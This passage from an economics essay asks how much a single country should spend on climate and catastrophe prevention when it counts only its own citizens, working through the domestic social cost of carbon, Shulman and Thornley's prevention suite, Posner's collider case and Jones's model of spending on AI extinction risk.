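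The effect did not shrink after 1980 in data for individual countries, and Lazarus found the paper persuasive enough to move towards its conclusion. But all 173 countries experienced the same global shocks, so adding countries is no substitute for adding years. Bilal and Känzig's better reply is a second dataset, which covers 43 countries from 1860. The effect there is at least as large, and the results are broadly similar before 1928 and after 1940.

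They also checked whether the economy could be driving temperature. Ordinary swings in emissions change global temperature by about 0.005°C from year to year, far too little to explain shocks of 0.1°C.

The objection about El Niño is harder to dismiss. In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) reran Bilal and Känzig's analysis and concluded that historical data cannot reliably show how much warming costs. According to Curtin, the results from 1960 onwards, which determine the social cost of carbon, are sensitive to El Niño. The results from the longer dataset are more robust, but it leaves out many of the countries most exposed to climate damage. Bilal and Känzig, however, report that their estimates barely change when they control for El Niño.

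Even if the effect remains after that check, their method works only if a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño does the same harm as a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases. El Niño shifts rainfall patterns around the world and then ends. Greenhouse warming is slower and more predictable, which gives farmers and builders time to prepare, but it also lasts.

The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, a hostile review of the first draft, points out that UN climate scientists find no clear worldwide trend in floods and think extreme winds have weakened outside the high latitudes. If warming worked as the short-run shocks suggest, floods and extreme winds should both have increased. This only partly weakens the explanation, because heat and drought cause most of the measured damage from extreme weather.

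### How long the damage lasts

Much of the headline effect depends on how long the warming lasts. Bilal and Känzig calculate that if a shock's warmth disappeared at once, output would fall by just over 5 percent at its worst. They track output for only ten years, so they assume that the effect on productivity follows a smooth curve and eventually returns to zero. This is more cautious than assuming that one hot year slows growth permanently.

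Applying the results to large, permanent warming is less cautious. In their model, a further 2°C by 2100 would leave American output 51 percent lower than it would otherwise be, and no historical shock was nearly that large. They reply that older studies extrapolate in the same way, and that similar results across periods suggest people have adapted little so far. People might still adapt more to greater warming.

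The model also implies that world output per head would already be about 25 percent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Spread over six decades, the difference is less than 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which economists could easily have missed among booms and recessions.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later estimates mostly fall between the old figure and the new one. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by EPA economists writing in their own names, applies the same climate and growth projections to several local-temperature studies. In the October 2026 version, a tonne emitted in 2030 costs Americans $10 to $65 in lost output. Adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99. The study leaves out Bilal and Känzig's method because other causes that change over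 time are harder to rule out with it.

Astier, Barrows and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate damages when regions trade*, still used local temperature but modelled how damage in one country spreads to others through trade. They estimate that each degree of warming lowers world output by 4.6 percent. In their tests on simulated economies, the usual comparisons between countries understated the damage, while the global-temperature method could err in either direction. If the American figure shrank in proportion to theirs, it would be about $50.

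The table converts these values into emissions cuts. The three middle rows are based on an assumed straight cost line between Bilal and Känzig's published results, with the same adjustment for gradual cuts.

| Source of the damage estimate | Domestic cost per tonne | Share of the US economy worth decarbonising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | $22 | 30% |
| Kopits and colleagues, output only | $10 to $65 | 26% to 42% |
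| Kopits and colleagues, with some deaths | $46 to $99 | 37% to 52% |
| Astier and colleagues, scaled to the US | about $50 | about 39% |
| Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | $226 | 86% |

The middle rows support substantial cuts even if no other country responds, but far less than 80 percent. Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, place Bilal and Känzig's estimate at the top of the published range and recommend treating it as one possibility within that range. That seems right for a government too, since the large effect depends on a short record but nobody has shown it to be an error.

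Cutting emissions may also cost more than the curve suggests. *Climate Damages and Decarbonization* (Känzig, 2025) estimates the cost at roughly €107 a tonne, based on how the European economy responded when regulators unexpectedly tightened the supply of carbon permits. This includes losses of income and jobs that engineering estimates leave out. A domestic value of $216 would still justify cuts at that price, but none of the values in the middle rows would.

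Bilal and Känzig's test also leaves out leakage, because it holds other countries' emissions fixed. If Americans burn less oil, its price falls and people elsewhere burn more. If foreign emissions rise by a quarter of a tonne for every tonne cut at home, the benefit to Americans falls from $226 to about $170, still twice the $80 cost of a typical policy. Leakage would have to reach 65 percent before the policy cost more than it benefited Americans. If the benefit without leakage were $99, the top of Kopits and colleagues' range, leakage of about 20 percent would be enough.

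### When size matters more than standing

Suppose economists believed that a tonne of emissions did $150 of damage worldwide, and then learned that the figure was $1,500. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage would now lose $150 from each tonne, as much as the whole world did under the old estimate. Its government could count only domestic damage and still justify every emissions cut that a global analysis used to recommend.

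Bilal and Känzig's local-temperature estimate for the whole world is $149 a tonne, less than their new estimate of $226 for Americans alone. On the same cost curve, giving everyone standing under the local-temperature estimate would raise the justified cut in American emissions from 30 percent to about 65 percent. Counting only Americans under the new estimate would raise it to 86 percent, so counting foreigners as well could add at most 14 percentage points.

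Under the old estimate, an emissions cut that costs $80 is worth $22 to Americans and $149 to the world, so it passes a cost-benefit test only if people outside the US have standing. If damage is more than about 3.6 times the old estimate, the cut passes on domestic benefits alone. This holds only if some of the extra damage falls within the country, and the smaller the country's share, the larger total damage must be for the cut to pass.

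If the disaster would kill everyone, the $60 billion AI licence would have to reduce the risk by 1.8 times as much as assumed to pass a cost-benefit test that excludes foreigners. Estimates of its effect could easily be wrong by more than that. If the disaster would strike mainly abroad, the licence would have to reduce the risk by about 176 times as much as assumed. A better estimate of the risk could settle the first case, but in the second the government would probably still have to decide whether to count foreigners.

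## US spending on catastrophe prevention, counting only Americans

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only Americans. Their calculation leaves out humanity's distant future, which especially concerns longtermists. Most voters have only limited concern for whether future generations ever exist, so a democratic government could not impose heavy burdens on them for tiny cuts in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley instead consider what Americans should buy for their own safety.

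### From 0.1 percentage points to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider three causes and take the probability of each over the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the danger stays constant. An American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

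Their suite of measures includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that tests rivers and sewage for new pathogens. They would also take American missiles off hair-trigger alert and pay for research on keeping powerful AI systems under control. They add up the costs to about $320 billion over ten years, then round up to $400 billion. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

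| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumed fall in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Each American's chance of dying if one happens (5 billion deaths among 9 billion people) | 5/9 |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Deaths prevented in expectation among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7 percent | $646 billion |
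| Part that goes to Americans already alive | $517 billion |

The last row is based on an estimate that people alive in 2025 would receive about 80 percent of the years of American life saved. The suite therefore returns $1.60 per dollar to Americans as a whole and $1.30 to those alive in 2025.

Most of the inputs are deliberately cautious. The value placed on a life is the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range, and the discount rate is the highest that the White House told agencies to use. The calculation assumes that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. The total also leaves out disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

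The margin is smaller if analysts value years of healthy life, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley estimate the benefits at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often cite, the suite as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

Their less cautious estimate assumes that the suite would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think is more likely. It also uses the department's main life value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. The benefit then rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk contributes most to the increase, multiplying the benefit by 5, while the higher life value multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

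### How small a cut in risk would be enough

Shulman and Thornley do not calculate the smallest cut in risk that would justify the spending, but it follows from their cautious figures:

break-even cut = 0.1 percentage points × cost ÷ $646 billion

To justify its cost, the whole suite needs to lower the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. The AI measures cost at most $10 billion, so they need to lower it by only 1 in 65,000.

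A much more expensive policy has to reduce the risk by far more to justify its cost. Suppose the United States gave up 1 percent of its output every year for ten years, for instance by delaying useful AI products. That would cost about $3.3 trillion at the output forecast for 2026, so the policy would have to lower the risk by half a percentage point, or 1 in 200.

| Measure and its cost to Americans | Only Americans already alive count | All Americans count | Everyone counts, values scaled to income | Everyone counts, equal values |
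|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy work, $10 billion | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Whole suite, $400 billion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 1 percent of US output for ten years, $3.3 trillion | 1 in 160 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 4,800 |

*Smallest cut in risk that justifies each measure. These are new calculations from Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, with costs paid at the start. The last two columns multiply the American benefit by 4 and by 24 and leave out any costs abroad.*

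Ord's figure for AI implies a risk of about 1 percent per decade. The $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it removed 1/700 of that risk. If the risk is anywhere near that large, a decade of competent research would very likely remove at least that share. To break even, the $3.3 trillion policy would have to remove almost half of the risk, or about a fifth with the higher life value and lower discount rate.

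Whether the government counts only Americans or everyone therefore hardly matters for the research programme, but it could easily determine whether the expensive policy is worthwhile. If a long delay lowered the risk by 1 in 500, Americans would lose on the cautious assumptions, but the world as a whole would gain unless the delay also imposed large costs on people abroad.

### An assumed cut in risk

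Nobody has measured what the suite would achieve. To make a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk seem plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in everything we are uncertain about. They claim that the suite would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 of every 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they had. The thought experiment clarifies what the number means but provides no evidence for it. A more useful comparison is with the 1.85 percent risk per decade, of which the suite would have to remove only about a twentieth.

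Ord objected to this step when Shulman and Thornley posted a draft online. He wrote that officials usually frown on speculative estimates that decide a large spending question, and that the suite passed the cost-benefit test only narrowly. Thornley replied that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but people who propose a programme are not always unbiased judges of it. The better defence is that the main calculation uses a fifth of the reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley expect.

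Even a fivefold allowance may not be enough. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. The top of that range is more than 3,000 times the bottom, and uncertainty that wide could push a benefit-cost ratio of 20 below 1.

Ord also pointed out that a government can buy part of the suite. Suppose the most effective half of the spending achieves 90 percent of the risk reduction. The other half then costs $200 billion and brings Americans about $65 billion in benefits, so the government should not buy it, even though the suite as a whole passes the cost-benefit test.

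Something like this is likely, because precautions overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

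Thornley accepted that a fuller analysis should deal with this problem, but replied that every measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test on more reasonable assumptions. The arithmetic supports this reply if their less cautious version is right, because the weaker half of the suite would then return about $800 billion in benefits at a cost of $200 billion.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one on its own would be worth the cost. One reason is that every large precaution leaves people poorer and less able to pay for the next. This doesn't matter much for the suite, which costs about 0.1 percent of American output a year, but it would matter more for several policies that each cost 1 percent.

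### Most of the money goes to pandemics

Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion. Shulman and Thornley take the Biden administration's request of $88.2 billion over five years for biodefence and double it to cover the decade. The pathogen-monitoring network adds $122 billion. The nuclear measures and the AI safety and governance measures each get up to $10 billion, about 3 percent of the total. A favourable result for the whole suite is therefore very little evidence about whether the AI spending is worthwhile.

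They answer that the pandemic measures would be worth funding even if no pandemic were ever worse than COVID-19. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the measures lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, they would be worth $32 billion a year to Americans, slightly more than they cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent about one in five of them to achieve that reduction.

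This reply is strong because it uses only American losses and an observed frequency instead of a guess about an unprecedented event. The margin is thin, though, and the one-in-five figure is again an assumption. The reply is more believable because the $16 trillion estimate used a projection of 625,000 American deaths, while the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million, and because the same measures would also give some protection against far worse diseases.

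If ordinary pandemics justify the $300 billion, the remaining $20 billion for AI and nuclear war has to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by only 1 in 32,000. The AI spending can't be justified in the same way as the pandemic spending, because there has been no AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19 from which to estimate a frequency. The case for it still depends on judgement about how great the danger is and how well the measures would work.

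### A measure that one country should refuse

Shulman and Thornley also imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. Americans would gain $646 billion from it, so the United States should not pay for it alone. A coalition of countries should fund it and share the cost.

They do not say how large the coalition would have to be. If its members share the cost in proportion to income and value lives in the same proportion, the United States would break even with partners whose combined output is about 55 percent of its own. If the whole world joined, the American share would fall to about $255 billion. The example depends on the cautious assumptions. At $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit to Americans is $1.6 trillion, and the United States should buy the measure even if nobody else contributes.

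Most countries have a weaker case for paying for the suite alone. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and Ord thought that its government valued each life at about a fifth of the American figure. The British benefit from the $400 billion suite would then be only about $26 billion. Even the less cautious estimate, about $320 billion, is too little to justify Britain paying the full cost.

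Shulman and Thornley replied that such countries could join a coalition. Ord agreed, but noted that international agreements are hard to reach even when they would benefit every party. Thornley was somewhat encouraged by the Montreal Protocol. The comparison with the protocol fits the $400 billion suite, which the United States should buy even if it acts alone, but not the $1 trillion measure.

### People abroad as an extra reason

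The suite would protect people in other countries too. Shulman and Thornley call this an additional reason to fund it. They also see a case for including foreigners in the analysis, because saving their lives matters morally and because the Biden administration already counted climate damage abroad, a practice that has since ended. Their argument doesn't depend on either point, since their totals exclude foreign lives. Including them would raise the $646 billion to about $2.6 trillion if the value of a life is scaled to income, or to $15.5 trillion if all lives are valued equally.

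Like Rowell, Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley have in mind refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, but the same money could help protect people abroad. Over a decade, it would cover about 4 percent of the suite's cost.

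Their figures also depend on people abroad, because they assume that Americans are exactly as likely to die in a catastrophe as everyone else. If Americans were half as likely to die, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the suite would fail the cost-benefit test under the cautious assumptions. A nuclear war with Russia would probably put Americans in more danger than most people, but a pandemic might put them in less.

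### Posner's collider, which counted the whole world

Two decades earlier, the American judge Richard Posner had also applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world, but he counted everyone on Earth. One case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a federally funded machine on Long Island that smashes gold ions together. A few people feared it might produce a "strangelet", a particle that would turn the matter around it into more of the same until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres wide. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. *The End of the World As We Know It?* reports that the Harvard physicists Hemel interviewed put the risk at zero or close to it.

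*The Black Hole Case* (2009) sets out Posner's calculation. He valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000, which makes $300 trillion, and doubled the total as a crude allowance for future generations. Discounting reduced it to $500 trillion. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over the machine's ten years of operation:

net benefit = $2.1 billion of research benefits − $1.7 billion of costs − $0.5 billion of expected loss = −$0.1 billion

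The collider fails the cost-benefit test only because Posner gave foreigners standing. Americans made up about a twentieth of the world's population, so their share of the expected loss was roughly $25 million. If he had counted only Americans, the collider would have had a net benefit of about $375 million.

The value of a life made an even larger difference. Posner cited research that put it at around $5 million, then cut it a hundredfold on the theory that people barely respond to such tiny risks. At $5 million per life, the expected loss to Americans alone is $2.5 billion, enough for the collider to fail the cost-benefit test. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, found none of the arguments for the lower value persuasive. *The Black Hole Case* objects that a death is just as bad whether or not it was likely. Posner also reserved the reduction for risks below 1 in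 a million, so it would not apply to Shulman and Thornley's suite, which changes each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800.

Posner's result was also sensitive to his other assumptions. Parson notes that the European laboratory CERN had put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, which cuts the expected loss from $500 million to $10 million. *The Black Hole Case* raises the research benefits to $350 million a year, from the $250 million that Posner admitted he had "plucked" out of the air, and lowers the value of a life to $35,000. With these changes, the collider shows a gain of about $1 billion.

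The United States would have created the danger here, which is a good reason for Posner to count foreigners, whether or not he had it in mind. That reason is weaker for most of the measures in Shulman and Thornley's suite, which would protect people from dangers that could arise anywhere.

But Posner did not count foreigners consistently. For abrupt climate change, he used a loss of $67 trillion to the United States alone, according to Parson. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, in Reason, reports that for bioterrorism he considered an attack that killed 100 million Americans. Ranking these dangers by his totals would mean comparing one country's losses with the whole world's.

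## How much one country should spend on AI risk: Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley assessed a package of measures with a fixed cost. Jones instead asks what share of GDP the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In his baseline case, it should spend almost a sixth of GDP every year for a decade, more than 100 times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. But his calculation seems to count only a tenth of the cost of this spending.

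### Trading consumption for survival

In Jones's model, a representative American earns an income, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. This goes on for one period, ten years in the baseline. At the end, either AI kills everyone, with probability δ, or the danger has passed for good. The person chooses x to maximise:

wellbeing = u(c) + (1 − δ) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, V is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's own life, and β discounts V by 1 percent a year. The formula includes nobody else's life, whether at home, abroad or in the future.

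The person should keep spending until the last dollar of safety is worth no more than the last dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of the person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. If those years are worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, the value of life is about 180. Suppose the risk is 1 percent and spending 1 percent more lowers it by 0.01 percent of its size. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

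That is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and the remaining risk both change as spending grows. Jones therefore adds a curve for the risk, which can be written as:

δ = permanent risk + removable risk × (1 − ξ)<sup>years of GDP spent</sup>

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody does anything, half of it is removable, and ξ is also one half. Spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5 percent.

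### From 15.8 percent to nothing

At these baseline values, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. That would be about $5 trillion a year for the United States today. This spending would eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
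|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

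Better safety measures do not always justify a larger budget. The person spends less than in the baseline if a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, because the money has little effect, but also if it removes four-fifths, because a smaller sum is enough to remove most of that risk.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, about half the baseline figure. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 13 percent.

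These frequencies depend on the ranges he chose. A third of the simulations gave zero because he treated very low values for the risk, or for how much money can reduce it, as just as likely as middle values. Someone with better evidence about the risk or the effect of spending would get a different fraction.

Zero is the best choice when even the first dollar of safety isn't worth its cost. Each later dollar achieves less than the one before, so there is no point in starting. Jones derives an approximate test, in which spending should be zero if this product is below 1:

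ξ × years of spending × value of eliminating all the removable risk

The last term is measured in years of GDP. A 40-year-old American will have about three-quarters of their remaining life left when the danger arrives, which after discounting is worth about 120 years of consumption. Halving a 1 percent risk to it is worth 0.6 years of consumption, or 0.6 years of GDP, since the model treats the two as the same. The baseline product is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the person should spend nothing.

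The approximation slightly understates the case for spending because it treats every dollar of a year's GDP as equally effective, when the first dollars are more effective than the last. The exact formula replaces ξ with −ln(1 − ξ), which raises that term from 0.5 to 0.69 and the product to 4.2.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The product of 3 depends on a mismatch of units. A country that spends a given share of GDP for ten years buys about ten times as much safety as it would in one year, so the formula multiplies by ten. But the country also gives up ten times as much consumption. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so he in effect subtracts only one year's cost.

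Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the baseline risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American. The recommended spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year adds up to 1.58 years' GDP over the decade, but by Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

Including all ten years' costs lowers the approximate product from 3 to 0.3 and the exact product from 4.2 to 0.42. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Over the ranges used in the simulations, the best amount would be zero in roughly 85 percent of cases instead of 33 percent.

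Large budgets are still justified, but only if the risk is larger. With the full cost included, a 10 percent risk justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year, and a 5 percent risk justifies 8.3 percent. The median estimate in the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although the researchers were not estimating the risk for a single decade.

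The corrected baseline is also a weak argument against smaller budgets, because its curve gives a low estimate of how much the first dollars reduce the risk. On that curve, the hundredth $100 billion still removes about four-fifths as much risk as the first. The cheapest and most useful precautions usually come first, especially on a problem that has received little money. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar spent on their suite reduces the risk more than 20 times as much as a dollar does in the baseline.

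In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is easy to justify. If only US residents count and each life is worth $10 million, that sum has to lower the risk by 1 in 34,000 to be worthwhile. On the baseline curve, it lowers the risk by about 1 in 93,000. The first $100 billion would therefore have to be nearly three times as effective as the curve implies, which is easy to believe, so this claim is much safer than the headline percentages.

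### What Americans have paid to stop asteroids

Jones compares AI with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He does not claim that this was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) objects that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. Preventing human extinction, by contrast, is a global public good. She also points out that Jones does not say who would spend the money, and suggests assuming that each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens.

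Chevalier offers asteroids as a closer comparison. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing into it. She puts the cost of American asteroid defence at $3 billion, which she calls generous, and guesses that it halved the risk of a collision that would destroy the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 83,000, which prevents about 4,100 deaths in expectation. The defence therefore cost about $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would allow.

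Chevalier takes this as a sign that Americans will spend far less to prevent extinction than the usual value of a life implies. But the low spending may only mean that the precaution was cheap. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm would probably have paid much more for it. As Chevalier notes, the calculation assumes that more money would have bought proportionally more safety, and a second spacecraft might have added little. Her account of the earlier years is better evidence of reluctance. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of the larger nearby asteroids by 2020, but at first gave it hardly any money to do so.

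Asteroid defence also easily passes a cost-benefit test that counts only domestic benefits. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, Americans gained about $31 billion of safety for the $3 billion they spent. The United States went ahead even though everyone else would benefit without paying. Europe spends about half as much per person, by Chevalier's estimate, and other countries spend almost nothing.

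### Extending the model to smaller countries

Jones calibrated his model to Americans and does not treat other countries. The calculations below extend it and are not his own.

Suppose the United States were smaller but just as rich per person, and each dollar it spent still lowered the worldwide risk by the same amount. In a country half the size, each dollar would protect half as many residents, so the product in the test for zero spending would also be half as large. On the approximate test, the product falls from 3 to below 1 once the country has less than a third of US GDP. On the exact test, the threshold is about 24 percent. A country smaller than that should spend nothing if it acts alone and counts only its own residents.

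The share of income a country should spend falls slowly at first and then quickly as its GDP gets smaller. Under the exact formula, with costs counted as Jones counts them, a country with half of US GDP should spend 13.3 percent of its income a year, one with a third should spend about 8 percent, and one with a quarter should spend only 1.5 percent.

Only the United States and China have a GDP above the threshold, which is $10.8 trillion on the approximate test and $7.7 trillion on the exact one. Business Today's *Top 10 Global Economies in 2026* (2026) gives IMF forecasts of $32.4 trillion for the United States, $20.9 trillion for China and $5.5 trillion for Germany, the third largest. If each country values a life in proportion to its income per head, only total GDP matters, so the lower incomes per head in China and Germany don't affect the result.

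Countries can also pass the threshold together. Germany and Japan have a combined GDP of $9.9 trillion, so on the exact test they should jointly spend something, even though neither should spend anything alone.

The next table gives the product for several countries. A value above 1 means that the country should spend something.

| Who pays, and whose lives count | Approximate test | Exact test | Exact test with all ten years' costs |
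|---|---|---|---|
| United States, residents only | 3 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| China, residents only | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Germany, residents only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Rich country of 5 million, residents only | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Any country, everyone counts, values scaled to income | 12 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Any country, everyone counts, one value for every life | 72 | 101 | 10 |

*New calculations from Jones's baseline assumptions.*

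With all ten years' costs included, no country should act alone on domestic benefits, because the GDP threshold for doing so rises to 2.4 times US GDP. At a larger risk of 5 percent, the threshold falls to 47 percent of US GDP, or about $15 trillion, and again only the United States and China are above it.

### When one country has already paid

Spending by one country also reduces the value of spending by another, because less removable risk is left. If the United States spends the 15.8 percent of GDP that Jones recommends, it eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk, so each further dollar does a third as much good. China's product on the exact test then falls from 2.7 to 0.9. China should therefore spend nothing, whereas it should spend about 15 percent of its GDP if no other country were spending.

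The same thing happens with full costs and a 5 percent risk. The United States should then spend 8.3 percent of GDP, which lowers China's product from about 1.4 to below 0.8. People in the rest of the world would still benefit from Chinese spending, but they are not counted in China's analysis.

### Counting foreign lives in a small country

Giving foreigners standing reverses the result for small countries. On the exact test, the country of 5 million has a product of 0.06, so the first dollar it spends brings its residents 6 cents' worth of safety. If everyone counts and values are scaled to income, the same dollar brings $17 worth. It would bring the same amount if the United States or China spent it, because the number of people counted no longer depends on which country pays.

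Foreigners need only partial standing for this. With values scaled to income, Germany's product exceeds 1 if Germans give a foreign life about 2 percent of the weight they give a German one. The country of 5 million would need to give foreign lives a weight of about 6 percent, or about 60 percent if all ten years' costs are included.

Full global standing can lead to an extreme result when only one country adopts it. Under the exact formula with Jones's costing, the country of 5 million should spend about three-quarters of its national income on AI safety. Its spending barely changes the worldwide risk, so the return on each extra dollar hardly falls. It should stop only when its residents are so poor that another dollar is worth as much to them as the safety it would buy for everyone else. Even with all ten years' costs included, it should spend about a fifth of its income. No government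 would do this, and a rule that required it would be a poor guide for a single finance ministry. The rule makes more sense for deciding what countries should spend together.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, takes that wider view by imagining a benevolent planner who decides for society as a whole. Even at a very low estimate of the danger, which they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would permanently give up at least 10 percent of consumption to avoid extinction. That figure is hard to compare with Jones's because the planner is guaranteed safety in return. It is an upper limit on what safety would be worth, and is little help in deciding how much to spend on measures that might fail.

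### What the extension leaves out

The assumption that every country's dollar is equally effective is probably wrong, because most countries have few AI developers to regulate. A government with developers can require safety tests, which may cost little and achieve a lot, while a government without them can only pay for research or diplomacy. This makes the gap between the United States and most other countries wider than GDP alone would make it.

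The conclusion that small countries should spend nothing is too strong, however, because the curve leaves out unusually cheap ways to reduce risk. A country of 5 million that values a life at $10 million should pay $10 million for any project that lowers the worldwide risk by more than 1 in 5 million. A good research group might manage that. Jones's threshold applies to general spending at his assumed rate of return, and a government with a better project should ignore it.

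The model also treats safety as something a country buys with part of its income while AI progress continues unchanged. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that dealing with the risk requires slowing AI, people abroad would bear part of the cost, so the figures of 17 and 101 would be too high for this kind of precaution.

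Finally, the extension lets other countries change how much they spend on safety but not how fast they build AI. If a slowdown in one country led another to speed up, each dollar spent on safety would reduce risk by less than the curve assumes, and might increase it.

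## Free-riding and racing among the countries that build AI

A government can believe that a precaution against AI catastrophe is worth its cost and still not take it. It may be free-riding, hoping that other countries will act and make its residents safer at no expense to them. Or it may be racing, fearing that other countries won't act and that slowing its own developers could let competitors abroad pull ahead while hardly reducing the danger.

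Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister and former economics professor, described the free-riding problem in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He treats human survival as a global public good that each government hopes others will pay for. He adds that companies and states profit from making AI more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to their rivals. Prevention also earns politicians little credit, because success means that nothing happens. For a country of Australia's size, he recommends excelling in one narrow field, such as biosecurity or AI evaluation. That advice fits Jones's model, in which a small country should spend nothing on general precautions but can still gain from an unusually good project.

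### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

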